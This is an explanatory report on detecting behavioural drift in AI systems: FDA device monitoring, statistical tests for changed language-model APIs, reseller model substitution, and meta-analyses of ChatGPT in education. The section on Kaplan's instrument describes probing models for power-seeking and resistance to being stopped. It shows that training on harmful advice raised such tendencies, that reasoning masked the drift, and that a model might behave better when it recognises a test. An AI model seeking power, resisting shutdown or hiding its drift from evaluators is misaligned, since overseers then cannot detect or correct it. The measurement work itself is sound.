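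These plans cover changes that a manufacturer makes. They could speed up a repair after a change in patients, but someone first has to notice that the device is performing worse. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that manufacturers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asks how hospitals and companies detect declining performance and what makes them investigate.

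Evidence from approved devices is scarce. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. Without a reliable initial measurement of a device's benefit to patients, it is hard to tell whether that benefit has declined, although the count itself does not measure drift.

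The FDA's work on monitoring is less advanced than its rules on planned changes.

| FDA work | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Guidance on predetermined change control plans | Final; current version from August 2025 |
| Guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lifetime | Draft since January 2025; a top priority to finalise in fiscal 2027 |
| Request for comment on performance in real use | Closed on 1 December 2025; not guidance |
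| Discussion paper on generative AI devices | Comments closed on 19 October 2026; draft guidance planned for fiscal 2027 |
| Contract with ECRI to develop a way to measure performance in hospitals | Awarded; no public timetable |

*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) describes the plans for fiscal 2027. The lifetime guidance was only a second-tier priority the year before.

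The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before it approves devices that generate text or other content, in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, reports that this monitoring could include repeated benchmark tests and clinician reviews of sample outputs. Lenz doubts the agency will accept the trade, because it has been reluctant in the past, and thinks some of the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

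Such a device may also run on a general-purpose model from another company. Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach* (2026) notes that manufacturers may have to monitor this underlying model as well as their own. This could be difficult because the providers of such models promise little about keeping them stable.

ECRI, a healthcare safety nonprofit, is looking for US hospitals to help it develop a way to measure AI devices over time. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, described the FDA contract at a conference on 18 November, and ECRI (2026) announced it formally on 3 December. ECRI has also extended its network for reporting problems with medical devices to cover AI, and has begun to receive reports.

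Schabacker urged hospitals to decide, before they introduce a device, who has the authority to intervene, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). According to the article, someone must also be responsible for overriding the device immediately, for suspending it across a unit, and for deciding when it is safe to use again. Michigan already had a committee with the authority to switch off its sepsis alert, and the committee did so within four weeks of the hospital admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

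## Testing from outside whether a named model has changed

A hospital can check a model's predictions against what happened to its patients, but customers of a commercial language model usually have no comparable outcomes to check against. They can still test whether the model's answers have changed, but they need to collect enough answers and know how much an unchanged system's answers vary.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting a change as a statistical comparison of two samples. A tester sends the same prompts several times each to the API and to a reference, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same system. For an open model, the reference can be the developer's published weights, run on a computer the tester controls. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the weights of their main models, so the reference has to be answers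 saved earlier from the same API. The test can then show that the system has changed, but not which version is better.

A benchmark score is a cruder check. Auditors often ask short questions and record only the model's most likely answer, which can stay the same while less likely ones change. A score on short questions is also weak evidence of how the model handles long texts or programs.

### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

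The test uses a measure of distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares how similar the answers are within each sample with how similar they are across the two samples:

MMD = average k(p, p′) + average k(q, q′) − 2 × average k(p, q)

Here p and p′ are two different answers from the reference, q and q′ are two different answers from the API, and k measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt. If both samples come from the same system, answers should be about as similar across the samples as within them, and the MMD should be close to zero. Gao and colleagues got the best results with a simple k that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token.

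Suppose a prompt asks for a colour, a fruit and an animal, and each source answers three times.

| Reference | API |
|---|---|
| red, apple, dog | blue, apple, cat |
| red, apple, cat | blue, plum, cat |
| red, pear, dog | blue, plum, dog |

The three pairs of reference answers share 2, 2 and 1 words, an average of 5/3. The three pairs of API answers also average 5/3. The nine pairs that combine a reference answer with an API answer share six words in total, an average of 2/3. The MMD is therefore 5/3 + 5/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 2.

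To find out whether chance could produce a distance of 2, the tester pools the six answers and calculates the distance for each of the ten ways to divide them into two groups of three. The original division gives the largest distance, the next largest is about 1.4, and the average is exactly 0. If the API and the reference were the same system, the original division would still give the largest distance one time in ten. That is too often to rule out chance, so three answers from each source are not enough, even though the API never returned "red".

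This version of the MMD can miss some changes completely. Suppose one system answers "red apple" or "green pear" equally often, and another answers "red pear" or "green apple" equally often. Each word is as common in its position in one system as in the other, so the MMD is zero, although the two systems never give the same answer. Other choices of k can detect any difference in principle, but they need far more data. For example, a k that counts only identical answers is of little use for long texts, because even an unchanged model rarely writes the same paragraph twice.

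The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real difference. Gao and colleagues measured it by altering five open models in known ways. They stored the weights less precisely, which makes a model cheaper to run, or added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks a text as machine-written. With 25 prompts, an average of ten answers to each and a false alarm rate of 5%, the median power was 77.4%, so the test typically missed a real change about a quarter of the time. The test was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

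The test detected additional training more than half the time after just one pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the new training consisted of computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. An update meant for one kind of task can therefore detectably change a model's output on quite different ones.

### Commercial services that differed from the original

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints through which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Each test cost less than a dollar. At the time, only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimisations that could alter the answers.

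Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. On the Wikipedia prompts, its version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI. The team did not share its results with any of the companies before publication.

A different distribution of answers is not necessarily worse. On programming problems, differences in MMD accounted for about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps between services. Some pairs of services produced very different text but had similar accuracy, often because both did badly in different ways, such as one writing incorrect code and the other writing nonsense.

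The test also does not identify the model behind an API. Fingerprinting tries to do that by sending specially designed prompts and comparing the answers with those of known models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a fingerprinting method called LLMmap on "shadow APIs". These are unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, often to people in countries where the developers do not sell access. The researchers found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers and examined three closely.

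Of the 24 endpoints Zhang and colleagues tested, 11 failed the fingerprint test and another three were noticeably far from the official model. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37% through the resellers. The researchers caution that a fingerprint matching another model supports the suspicion of a substitution, but a poor score could also come from an unstable service. Passing the test doesn't guarantee that an endpoint will keep serving the official model, since a reseller can switch models the next day.

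Cryptography could in principle prove which model produced an answer, but the provider would have to cooperate, and Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small model. For now, outsiders have to rely on statistical evidence, and anyone who buys access through a reseller also has to rule out the reseller as the cause of an apparent change.

### A GPT-4o effect that disappeared for a few weeks

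One of the most dramatic reports of drift under a dated model name involved a reseller. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, studied agents that learn from the verdicts of an AI judge, in this case gpt-4o-2024-08-06, a snapshot that should not change.

Liu's agent could choose among 11 styles of answering, such as working step by step or using analogies. In each round it picked a style at random according to a set of weights, and another model wrote one answer in that style and one in a standard style. GPT-4o then chose the better answer. If the agent's style won, its weight went up, and if it lost, its weight went down. (These weights are just 11 numbers that the agent keeps, not the weights of a language model.) Liu wanted to know whether preferences learned on text tasks carried over to visual tasks, and measured this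 as

γ = ‖w₁ − w₂‖ / ‖w₂‖

Here w₁ is the agent's final set of weights after training on text tasks and then visual ones, w₂ is its final set after training only on visual tasks, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. If the earlier training makes no difference, γ is 0. Liu counts a γ above 0.5 as strong.

| Date in 2026 | Service | Runs | Average γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | api2d | 8 | 1.176 |
| June | api2d | 8 | 0 in every run |
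| 27 June | DMXAPI | 5 | 1.254 |

The May runs ranged from 0.738 to 1.741, so chance cannot explain eight zeros in June. Liu concludes that "the only plausible explanation is a silent model update". But the last row of the table counts against this, because the effect was back on 27 June with the same snapshot. If OpenAI did update the snapshot, it must have undone the update within weeks or applied it to only some customers.

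A change at api2d, the intermediary that passed on the requests in May and June, is at least as plausible. The intermediary could have sent them to a different model, as some resellers in Zhang and colleagues' audit appear to have done. Nobody ran the fingerprint test on api2d's answers in June. A same-day comparison with OpenAI's own API would also have helped, but it is unclear whether anyone made one, because Liu describes the DMXAPI runs in one passage as a replication through the official API and says in another that no such replication was attempted.

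A fault in the experiment would explain the zeros even better. The agent picks its styles at random, so even a judge giving random verdicts would leave it with slightly different weights each time. In Liu's baseline with a random judge, the weights ended up clearly uneven. For γ to be exactly 0, the two sets of weights must be identical. That would happen if the verdicts never reached the agent, perhaps because the requests failed or the software could not read the replies, and all the weights kept their starting values.

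Other results in the paper support the same reading. A separate test with GPT-4o gave zero for both accuracy and unevenness, and Liu excluded it as a "data artifact". Exact zeros were also common with other judges, occurring in 83% of 30 runs with a Qwen model and 97% of 30 runs in which DeepSeek judged its own answers. A log of the June verdicts could show whether GPT-4o's judgements had changed or had never arrived. Without one, this case is weak evidence that a dated OpenAI model changed, though it is a good example of how easily a broken measurement can look like drift.

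### A Claude model that stopped reasoning at low effort

The second case is better documented. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* found changes in Claude Sonnet 4.6 between June and August 2026, although Anthropic uses that name for a single snapshot. The earlier figures for the share of runs with reasoning, 59% and then 100%, come from two different settings. Haonan Huang, who ran the study at Princeton University, found that the share fell from 59% to zero at the low-effort setting and reached 100% only at the maximum setting.

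| What Huang measured | June | August |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with reasoning at low effort | 59% | 0% |
| Bias from the order of the options, reasoning off | −0.176 | −0.091 |
| Bias towards "no" in either wording of the question, reasoning off | −0.273 | −0.273 |
| Two dilemmas about veterinary care | Answered | Refused |

A broken experiment is a less likely explanation here than in the GPT-4o case, because one of the two biases was the same to three decimal places. Chance could account for part of the fall in the other bias, which was measured on only 11 groups of matched questions, but two larger comparisons found similar falls of 41% to 48%.

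Huang sent these questions through Anthropic's command-line program, which adds its own text to every request. That text stayed the same over the summer except for the date and version number, so it probably did not cause the changes, although the model could read the new date.

The remaining possible cause is a change on the servers, which Anthropic's promise of fixed weights does not cover. A stricter safety classifier could explain the new refusals, and a new rule about when to reason could explain the missing reasoning. Neither obviously explains why the bias from the order of the options halved with reasoning switched off. Huang does not claim to know the cause and calls the result behavioural drift "under an unchanged recorded model identifier". The evidence supports no stronger conclusion, because an outsider cannot inspect the servers or confirm that the weights stayed the same.

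Huang also ran null tests, which measure how much a model's answers vary when no drift is suspected. Identical prompts, sent again after two to four weeks, got the same answer 97.5% of the time from Claude Haiku 4.5 and 98.8% of the time from Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer 85.6% of the time, after two weeks or less. If 10% of answers differed between two dates, that would be a warning sign for either Claude model but ordinary for Luna, so each model needs its own null test.

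### An instrument with a known precision

Neither Liu nor Huang could say in advance how small a change their methods would detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University published in October 2026, aims to measure that. Kaplan compares the task to testing a laboratory scale, where a technician weighs the same object twice and then weighs objects of known weight before trusting the scale.

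The instrument measures a model's dispositions, or stable tendencies in behaviour. Thirty questions test self-interest, meaning whether the model turns down resources or influence that its task does not require. Another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and 35 harmful requests test whether it refuses them. Kaplan used two open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which cannot.

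Each question in the first two sets comes in six paraphrases, so the result depends less on one choice of words. Wording can matter a great deal. When Huang reworded the moral questions given to GPT-5.6 Luna, the model's bias towards affirming whatever a question proposed fell from 0.42 to 0.13. But paraphrases add less evidence than new questions, because a model tends to answer all six similarly. Kaplan therefore treats the 180 prompts in a set as 30 independent questions. Treating them as 180 would have made some results look up to 1.7 times as precise as they were.

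Both versions of a model answer the same prompts, and Kaplan calculates the difference between them on each prompt. Some prompts elicit the tested behaviour from almost any model and others from none. Pairing the answers removes this variation, which could otherwise hide a small difference between versions.

For the null test, each version answered every prompt twice. On self-interest, the two samples from the same version typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

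The smallest change that the instrument detects 80% of the time is

minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

The standard error is the typical size of the random error in a comparison. It shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a change half as large takes four times as many questions. For Qwen with reasoning on, 30 questions could reveal a drift of about 3 points in self-interest, and detecting a drift of 1.5 points would take about 120. For noisier models, the smallest drift that 30 questions could reveal was 6.5 to 11 points. For the harmful requests, which had no paraphrases, the smallest detectable drift was 11 to 23 points.

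Rare behaviour is even harder to track. Kaplan calculates that a study would need about 4,000 independent answers from each version to distinguish a misbehaviour rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%. Published studies often report differences of that size based on far fewer independent questions.

### Drift that appeared only with reasoning switched off

Kaplan tested whether the instrument responds to real drift by deliberately causing it. He trained copies of each model on 6,000 medical questions with answers. One copy was trained only on correct answers, and the others on sets in which a known share of the answers was subtly harmful. Every copy got the same amount of training, so any difference between them should come from the harmful answers. The first three rows of the table show how much the share of answers that declined extra power or resources changed, in percentage points, compared with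 the copy trained only on correct advice.

| Share of harmful answers in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | Not tested | Not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions, Qwen, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
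| Harmful answers to new medical questions, Qwen, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

With reasoning on, Qwen's answers barely changed until 90% of the advice in its training was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights gave answers that shifted steadily further as the harmful share rose. At 75%, a tester would have found no significant change in self-interest with reasoning on, but a 30-point drop with it off.

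The 75% result also shows why a finding of "no change" needs to come with a limit on how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan reports this limit as an equivalence bound, the narrowest range around zero that contains the comparison's 90% confidence interval. With reasoning on, the bound was 3 points either way, so the test could have missed a drift of up to about that size. This bound does not apply to the model with reasoning off. For some other comparisons, including the 25% copy with reasoning off, 30 questions were too few to rule out a drift of 5 points.

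A little reasoning was enough to hide most of the change. In a separate experiment, Kaplan cut off Qwen's reasoning after 256 tokens, or a few sentences, usually before the model had finished. At 75% harmful advice, this reduced the drift from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots or a repeated sentence also seemed to hide some of the drift, but the effect was smaller and less certain.

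The reasoning did not appear to hide bad intentions, since it was about as well behaved as the answers. Kaplan offers other explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how Qwen answers when it does not reason. Reasoning may also restore some of the effect of the model's original safety training. Part of the gap could come from the scoring scale, because nearly all of Qwen's answers were already good with reasoning on, which made small differences hard to detect, but this cannot account for most of a 30-point gap.

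Providers and customers often shorten reasoning to save time or money, as Anthropic did in Claude Code. Kaplan's result suggests that this change can expose behaviour that tests at the old setting missed. He recommends testing reasoning models both ways and reporting the setting.

Tests on two small open models provide limited evidence about GPT-6 or Claude. The drift came from deliberate training on harmful advice, not from a provider's update, and most levels of harmful advice had only one training run. The same unmodified model also gave results up to 3 points apart on different servers. That difference is too small to explain the 30-point gap, but it is as large as the smallest drift the instrument can detect.

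The questions also look like test questions. Two AI judges rated them 6 out of 7 on average for how likely they were to come from a test rather than a real user. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the instrument will underestimate its drift. Kaplan found no sign of this, since the questions that looked most like a test showed about as much drift as the rest. He did not test a model that hides its drift on purpose.

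### What an AI judge can and cannot measure

Few researchers can read thousands of answers, so most drift studies use another language model to score them. Kaplan's scorer, Llama 3.3 70B, gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored the same answers again. It accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise in the comparisons, and most of the rest came from the tested models' own randomness. Under these conditions, adding questions improves a test more than using a better scorer does.

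Kaplan also argues that a judge need not be more capable than the model it scores, because if it makes the same mistakes before and after an update, they cancel out in the comparison. This is right for a model that has not changed, but a consistent judge can still make a real change look smaller. The judge in the medical test recognised only 77% of the answers known to be harmful. If it missed the same share of Qwen's harmful answers, the measured rate of 54% would correspond to a true rate of about 70%. If a change involves only differences the judge cannot recognise, the test will not detect it.

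Some scoring tasks suit AI judges better than others. In Huang's study, two AI judges from different companies disagreed about whether some answers took a side, but when both thought an answer did, they always agreed on which side. On a sample of answers chosen to be difficult, Huang's own labels matched one judge's 88% of the time and the other's 78%.

The mistakes no longer cancel if the judge changes between the two measurements, which is a risk when the judge is a commercial model behind a floating name. Liu cites a 2026 method by Li that compares results on fixed "anchor" items to tell whether the system or its judge has drifted, and that was correct in all 240 tests. A simpler precaution is to save the old answers and have one judge score old and new together. The researchers who found that GPT-5's behaviour had reversed within two months did this, using GPT-5 to grade both sets of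 conversations.

### Testing an update before accepting it

A company that uses a model through an API can often stay on its current snapshot for a while and compare it with the new one. The methods above suggest a procedure for doing so:

1. Collect cases from real work, including rare ones in which a mistake would be expensive, and decide what counts as a pass.
2. Run the current version on all of them several times. The differences between these runs show how much noise to expect.
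3. Run the new version on the same cases, on the same day, through the same service and with the same settings.
4. Compare the results case by case, and count regressions separately from improvements.
5. Repeat the test with less reasoning if the product may ever run that way.
6. Save every answer with its date, settings and model name, so that a later test has something to compare.

How a request reaches the model matters, as well as the settings. Huang advises researchers to send requests directly to the API, because software development tools add their own instructions. In its default configuration, Anthropic's command-line program added a 17,766-character system prompt and descriptions of 30 tools to a question. Liu recommends repeating the baseline measurements every month, which would also catch changes the provider does not announce.

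Running each case only once would produce many false alarms. Suppose a company has 200 cases, the current version passes each one 90% of the time, and the "new" version is identical. With one run each, about 18 cases would pass on the old version and fail on the new one (200 × 0.9 × 0.1), and about 18 others would seem to improve. If the company instead ran the new version five times on each case and counted a regression only when at least three runs failed, it would expect about two false alarms.

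An overall score can also hide a large change in one kind of behaviour. In Kaplan's preliminary test of seven dispositions, training on harmful advice lowered the overall score by 2.6 points, which could have been chance, but the score for self-interest fell by about 18. A business that cares about refusals, output format and accuracy needs a separate result for each.

No single signal in these studies predicts which cases are most likely to regress, so testers cannot rely on one to reduce the number of tests. The distance between two sets of answers shows that something has changed, but is only moderately related to accuracy. Readings of a model's internal activity are sensitive but hard to interpret. In Kaplan's experiment, training on correct advice moved Qwen's internal reading for power-seeking without making its answers more self-interested. That shift was about twice as large as the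 further shift that harmful advice added. How closely a question resembled a test did not predict how much the answers to it would drift.

Huang came closest to a prediction, using measurements from 20 moral dilemmas to forecast how strongly Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to ten new ones would depend on the word "no" and on the order of the options. Forecasts of the two averages were off by only about 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, but for individual dilemmas the correlation between forecast and result was 0.20 for the word and 0.39 for the order. Huang tested bias in an unchanged model, and predicting which cases an update will break is probably harder. A company that depends on particular cases therefore has to run them on the new version.

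## Research on whether ChatGPT helps students learn

An education researcher may need a whole term to run one experiment and another year to publish it, while a company can rerun its tests within days of a model update. By the time the study is published, the next class may be using a different model under the same name. Meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies, come even later.

In May 2025, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University published the best-known meta-analysis on ChatGPT and learning. They combined 51 studies published between November 2022 and February 2025, and reported that ChatGPT had a large positive effect on students' performance. The journal, *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, retracted the paper on 22 April 2026. By then the paper had more than 500 citations and nearly half a million readers, according to Computing's *Publisher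 withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* (2026).

### A large effect and a retraction

Wang and Fan reported an effect on learning performance of g = 0.867. Hedges' g expresses the difference between two groups in units of the spread of their scores:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

Here M₁ is the average score of the students who used ChatGPT, M₂ is that of the comparison group, s is the standard deviation (roughly, how far a typical student's score lies from the average), and J is a small-sample correction slightly below 1. Suppose each group has 35 students, M₁ is 68.8, M₂ is 60, and s is 10. Then J is 0.989 and g is 0.87. If scores follow a bell curve, an average student in the ChatGPT group would score higher than about 81% of the comparison group. With a g of 0.5, the figure would be 69%.

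According to the retraction notice, the paper was retracted because "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" had undermined the editor's confidence in the analysis and its conclusions. The notice did not list the discrepancies, as GovTech's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026) notes, and Wang and Fan did not reply to the journal.

In *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*, Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic of the Arctic University of Norway reported numerous errors in the data taken from the original studies, inconsistent reporting and problems with the analysis. Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) adds that the number of included studies varied within Wang and Fan's paper, that one of those studies had itself been retracted, and that Wang and Fan had not weighted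 the studies properly. Their own chart of the individual results pointed to an effect nearer 0.5. Springer Nature, the publisher, confirmed that it had retracted Wang and Fan's paper largely because of Ingebrigtsen and Lukic's critique.

Weighting matters because small studies are less precise. If a study of 20 students finds an effect of 2.0 and a study of 400 finds 0.2, the simple average is 1.1. Weighting each result by its number of students gives 0.29.

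Small studies also make a review vulnerable to publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more often than negative or unclear ones. The Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi found that 33 of the 51 studies had fewer than 35 students in the ChatGPT group. With 35 students in each group, a difference has to reach a g of about 0.47 to be statistically significant. If journals published only significant positive results from studies of this size, the published average would be at least 0.47 even if ChatGPT had no effect.

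*LLAMA LIMA*, a review of research on mathematics teaching (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026), reports that other researchers reanalysed Wang and Fan's data within six days and found substantial publication bias. The corrected effect was 0.37, but the researchers concluded that there was no evidence of an effect, so this estimate was presumably very uncertain.

None of these criticisms concerns model versions. The paper treated ChatGPT as one unchanging tool, but the journal retracted it for other reasons. A review with flawless statistics could also treat ChatGPT this way.

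### What "ChatGPT" meant in those years

ChatGPT changed considerably during the period that Wang and Fan covered.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT launches with a GPT-3.5 model |
| 14 March 2023 | Paying subscribers get GPT-4, while free users stay on GPT-3.5 |
| During 2023 | Paying subscribers can let ChatGPT browse the web |
| February 2024 | OpenAI starts testing memory across conversations, and extends it to most users during the year |
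| May 2024 | GPT-4o launches, with limited access for free users |
| July 2024 | GPT-4o mini replaces GPT-3.5 for free users |
| October 2024 | Paying subscribers get a built-in search function, and free users get it in December |

ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students with questions and hints instead of just giving answers, came out in July 2025, too late for any study in the review to have tested it.

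Because experiments take time to publish, many of the 51 studies probably used GPT-3.5, which ChatGPT no longer offered when Wang and Fan's paper appeared. Wang and Fan nevertheless recommended that governments promote ChatGPT in education, although by then it ran on models that few of the studies could have tested.

Even students in the same class can use different versions of ChatGPT. *Using Generative AI in Software Design Education* (2025) describes a course in which students worked in 36 teams with their own ChatGPT accounts. One team paid for GPT-4 Turbo, while most students used the free GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers reasonably thought that one team would not change their overall findings, but a more even split between the two models could have. The model can also change partway through a course. Wang and Fan found the best results when students used ChatGPT for four to eight weeks,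 and a course of that length in spring 2024 could easily have started before GPT-4o was released and ended afterwards.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of the 51 studies named a version and a date. The closest evidence is in *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026), which examined 46 comparisons between ChatGPT and other teaching from Wang and Fan's review. Of these, 25 described the ChatGPT lessons fully enough to repeat, 14 described them partially, and seven gave little more than a label. The check had no separate item for the model version, so even some of the 25 may not have named it.

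Other reviews leave the same gap. Liu, Zuo and Lu combined 37 studies and compared them on nine characteristics, including students' level, the subject and the length of the course, but not the model version. Strohmaier and colleagues did record the state of the technology. When a study did not report its model, they used the year of the experiment instead, but they do not state how often they had to. (The next section covers audits of version reporting in other fields.)

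A study can report its use of ChatGPT well in a few sentences. Kilde-Westberg, Johansson and Enger (2024), in *Generative AI as a lab partner*, observed 19 Swedish high school students using ChatGPT in a physics experiment. They reported that the students used the free GPT-3.5 between 5 and 28 March 2024. They gave the dates because ChatGPT's behaviour changes over time even when the model stays the same. They also cleared the account's chat history between groups so that earlier conversations could not influence later ones.

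### How one average can hide two versions

The average effect across several versions of a chatbot may not match the effect of any one version. Suppose that an older version confuses students with wrong explanations and a newer one helps them. Two reviews each combine 40 equally precise studies, but the second review was published later and includes more studies of the newer version. The numbers are invented.

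| | Effect (g) | Studies in the first review | Studies in the second review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | −0.2 | 20 | 10 |
| Newer version | 0.6 | 20 | 30 |
| **Average effect** | | **0.2** | **0.4** |

The first review reports a small benefit, although the older version of ChatGPT harms learning and the newer one helps a lot. The second review reports twice that benefit, although neither version has changed. A school that relied on either review would underestimate the newer version.

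The opposite is just as possible. A better model can do more of a student's homework, so the student might practise less and learn less. If the older version had an effect of 0.6 and the newer one −0.2, the first review would still report an average of 0.2, and the school could not tell from that average that it was now buying the harmful version.

It is not known whether real versions differ this much. Strohmaier and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.52 for studies with technology from 2023 and 0.74 for those with technology from 2025. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely (0.23 to 0.84 and 0.40 to 1.06), and the researchers call the evidence for a link between the technology's year and the effect inconclusive. They analysed each study characteristic separately, so if the later studies used better teaching methods, that could explain part of the difference.

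### Teaching methods as a rival explanation

Many education researchers think the studies have a more basic problem than differences between ChatGPT versions. Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in Education*, argue that the studies often changed the teaching method and the tool at the same time. If one group solves problems with ChatGPT's help and the other with no help, the first group might do better because of ChatGPT or because it got help at all, and a teacher or a textbook with worked answers might have done as well.

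The debate over whether technology improves learning is much older than ChatGPT. In 1983 the education researcher Richard Clark argued that media such as television or computers do not themselves improve learning, and that the apparent benefits usually come from the teaching methods used with them. Robert Kozma replied in 1991 that a medium can make certain methods possible, so medium and method can work together. Both called for rigorous research methods that account for how complex learning with technology is.

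Weidlich and colleagues argue that a study's result is interpretable only if the study describes exactly what the ChatGPT group did, describes what the comparison group did, and uses a test that measures learning. They checked some of the experiments in another large meta-analysis, by Deng and colleagues, and found that only a small minority met all three conditions.

Lawson and colleagues checked both meta-analyses in full. The table shows how well the two groups matched in the comparisons from Wang and Fan's review. Practice applies only to the 36 comparisons that tested learning directly.

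| What should be the same in both groups | Same | Different | Too little information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching method | 4 | 17 | 25 |
| Practice for the final test | 15 | 4 | 17 |
| Time spent learning | 16 | 2 | 28 |

Only three of the 46 comparisons clearly met every condition that applied to them. If all the unclear cases had been well matched, the number would be 29. The gap is wide because many of the studies reported so little. In 16 of the 17 cases where teaching methods differed, the difference favoured the ChatGPT group.

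Studies can compare ChatGPT with a teacher who uses the same teaching method. In one study that Lawson and colleagues describe, students learned an image-processing technique through a dialogue, either with ChatGPT or with a teacher trained to teach that way. Both groups could ask questions, so a difference in their results would be better evidence of the effect of ChatGPT itself.

In eight of the 46 comparisons, students in the ChatGPT group could also use ChatGPT during the final test. Such a test measures how well students perform with the tool and shows little about what they have learned. In a translation study from Deng and colleagues' review, for example, one group translated the test passage with ChatGPT and the other had to work without any technology.

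Another 10 comparisons did not test learning directly and relied on measures such as students' own reports of motivation. This left 28, of which 18 favoured ChatGPT. Only two of those 18 had clearly comparable groups, so most of the positive results cannot be confidently credited to ChatGPT. This doesn't prove that ChatGPT has no effect, because none of the six comparisons that found no significant difference had clearly comparable groups either.

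The agreement between the two meta-analyses is also weaker support than it seems. Deng and colleagues found a similar effect of 0.70, but their review included 31 of Wang and Fan's 51 articles. The other 20 included a duplicate, a retracted paper, an article without a comparison group and another meta-analysis.

This mixing of causes, called confounding, is a more serious problem than a missing version number. The result of a well-matched experiment with GPT-3.5 is still valid for GPT-3.5, though it may not apply to a later model. But if teaching methods differed between the groups, the result doesn't isolate the effect of ChatGPT even for the version the students used, and naming that version wouldn't fix the problem.

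How students use a tool can also change the result, even when the tool stays the same. Lawson and colleagues cite a study in which students learned less when they asked the system for solutions than when they asked for explanations. But the way students use a chatbot and its version are not entirely separate, because an update can change whether it answers the same request with a full solution or a hint. An experiment could separate their effects by teaching four groups, one for each combination of two versions and two ways of using them.

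### Newer reviews

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on programming. Its ten studies of learning had 1,069 participants and compared the exam results of students who had learned with and without AI. The average effect was 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.47. The interval includes both a slight harm and a useful benefit, so this result is not evidence that AI makes no difference.

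The average combined two different results. In most of the studies, students could not use AI in the exam, and the effect was −0.06 (−0.36 to 0.24). In the three studies where the AI group could use it, the effect was 0.76 (0.24 to 1.28). The kind of exam accounted for about 45% of the variation between studies. Students did better when they could use AI in the exam, but there was no sign that they had learned more. Wang and Fan's average also included studies with AI-assisted tests, so it may have been too high for the same reason.

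Maier and colleagues found little evidence that better models had produced larger benefits. In their separate analysis of programmers' productivity, the average effect stayed at about 0.33 as they added studies from 2022 to 2025. However, a running average changes slowly because it includes all the earlier studies. If ten studies average 0.3 and an eleventh finds 0.8, the running average rises only to 0.35. A clear improvement in recent models could therefore be hard to see in the average.

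The results are more positive in mathematics. Strohmaier and colleagues run a living meta-analysis, a method medical researchers developed for fields where evidence changes quickly. Every two months, they search for new studies, add those that qualify and recalculate the results. The sixth version, from November 2026, covers 37 studies with 6,061 participants. The average effect is 0.52, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true average) from 0.32 to 0.72. This interval overlaps with the one for programming, so the true difference between the two subjects may be smaller than the difference between their averages.

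The effect in mathematics was 0.68 when AI supplemented a teacher's lessons but only 0.09 when it replaced the teacher. The evidence for this difference was much stronger than the evidence for an effect of newer technology, which supports the view that teaching methods matter more than the technology. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the researchers could classify the teacher's role in every study but sometimes had to guess the technology from the year.

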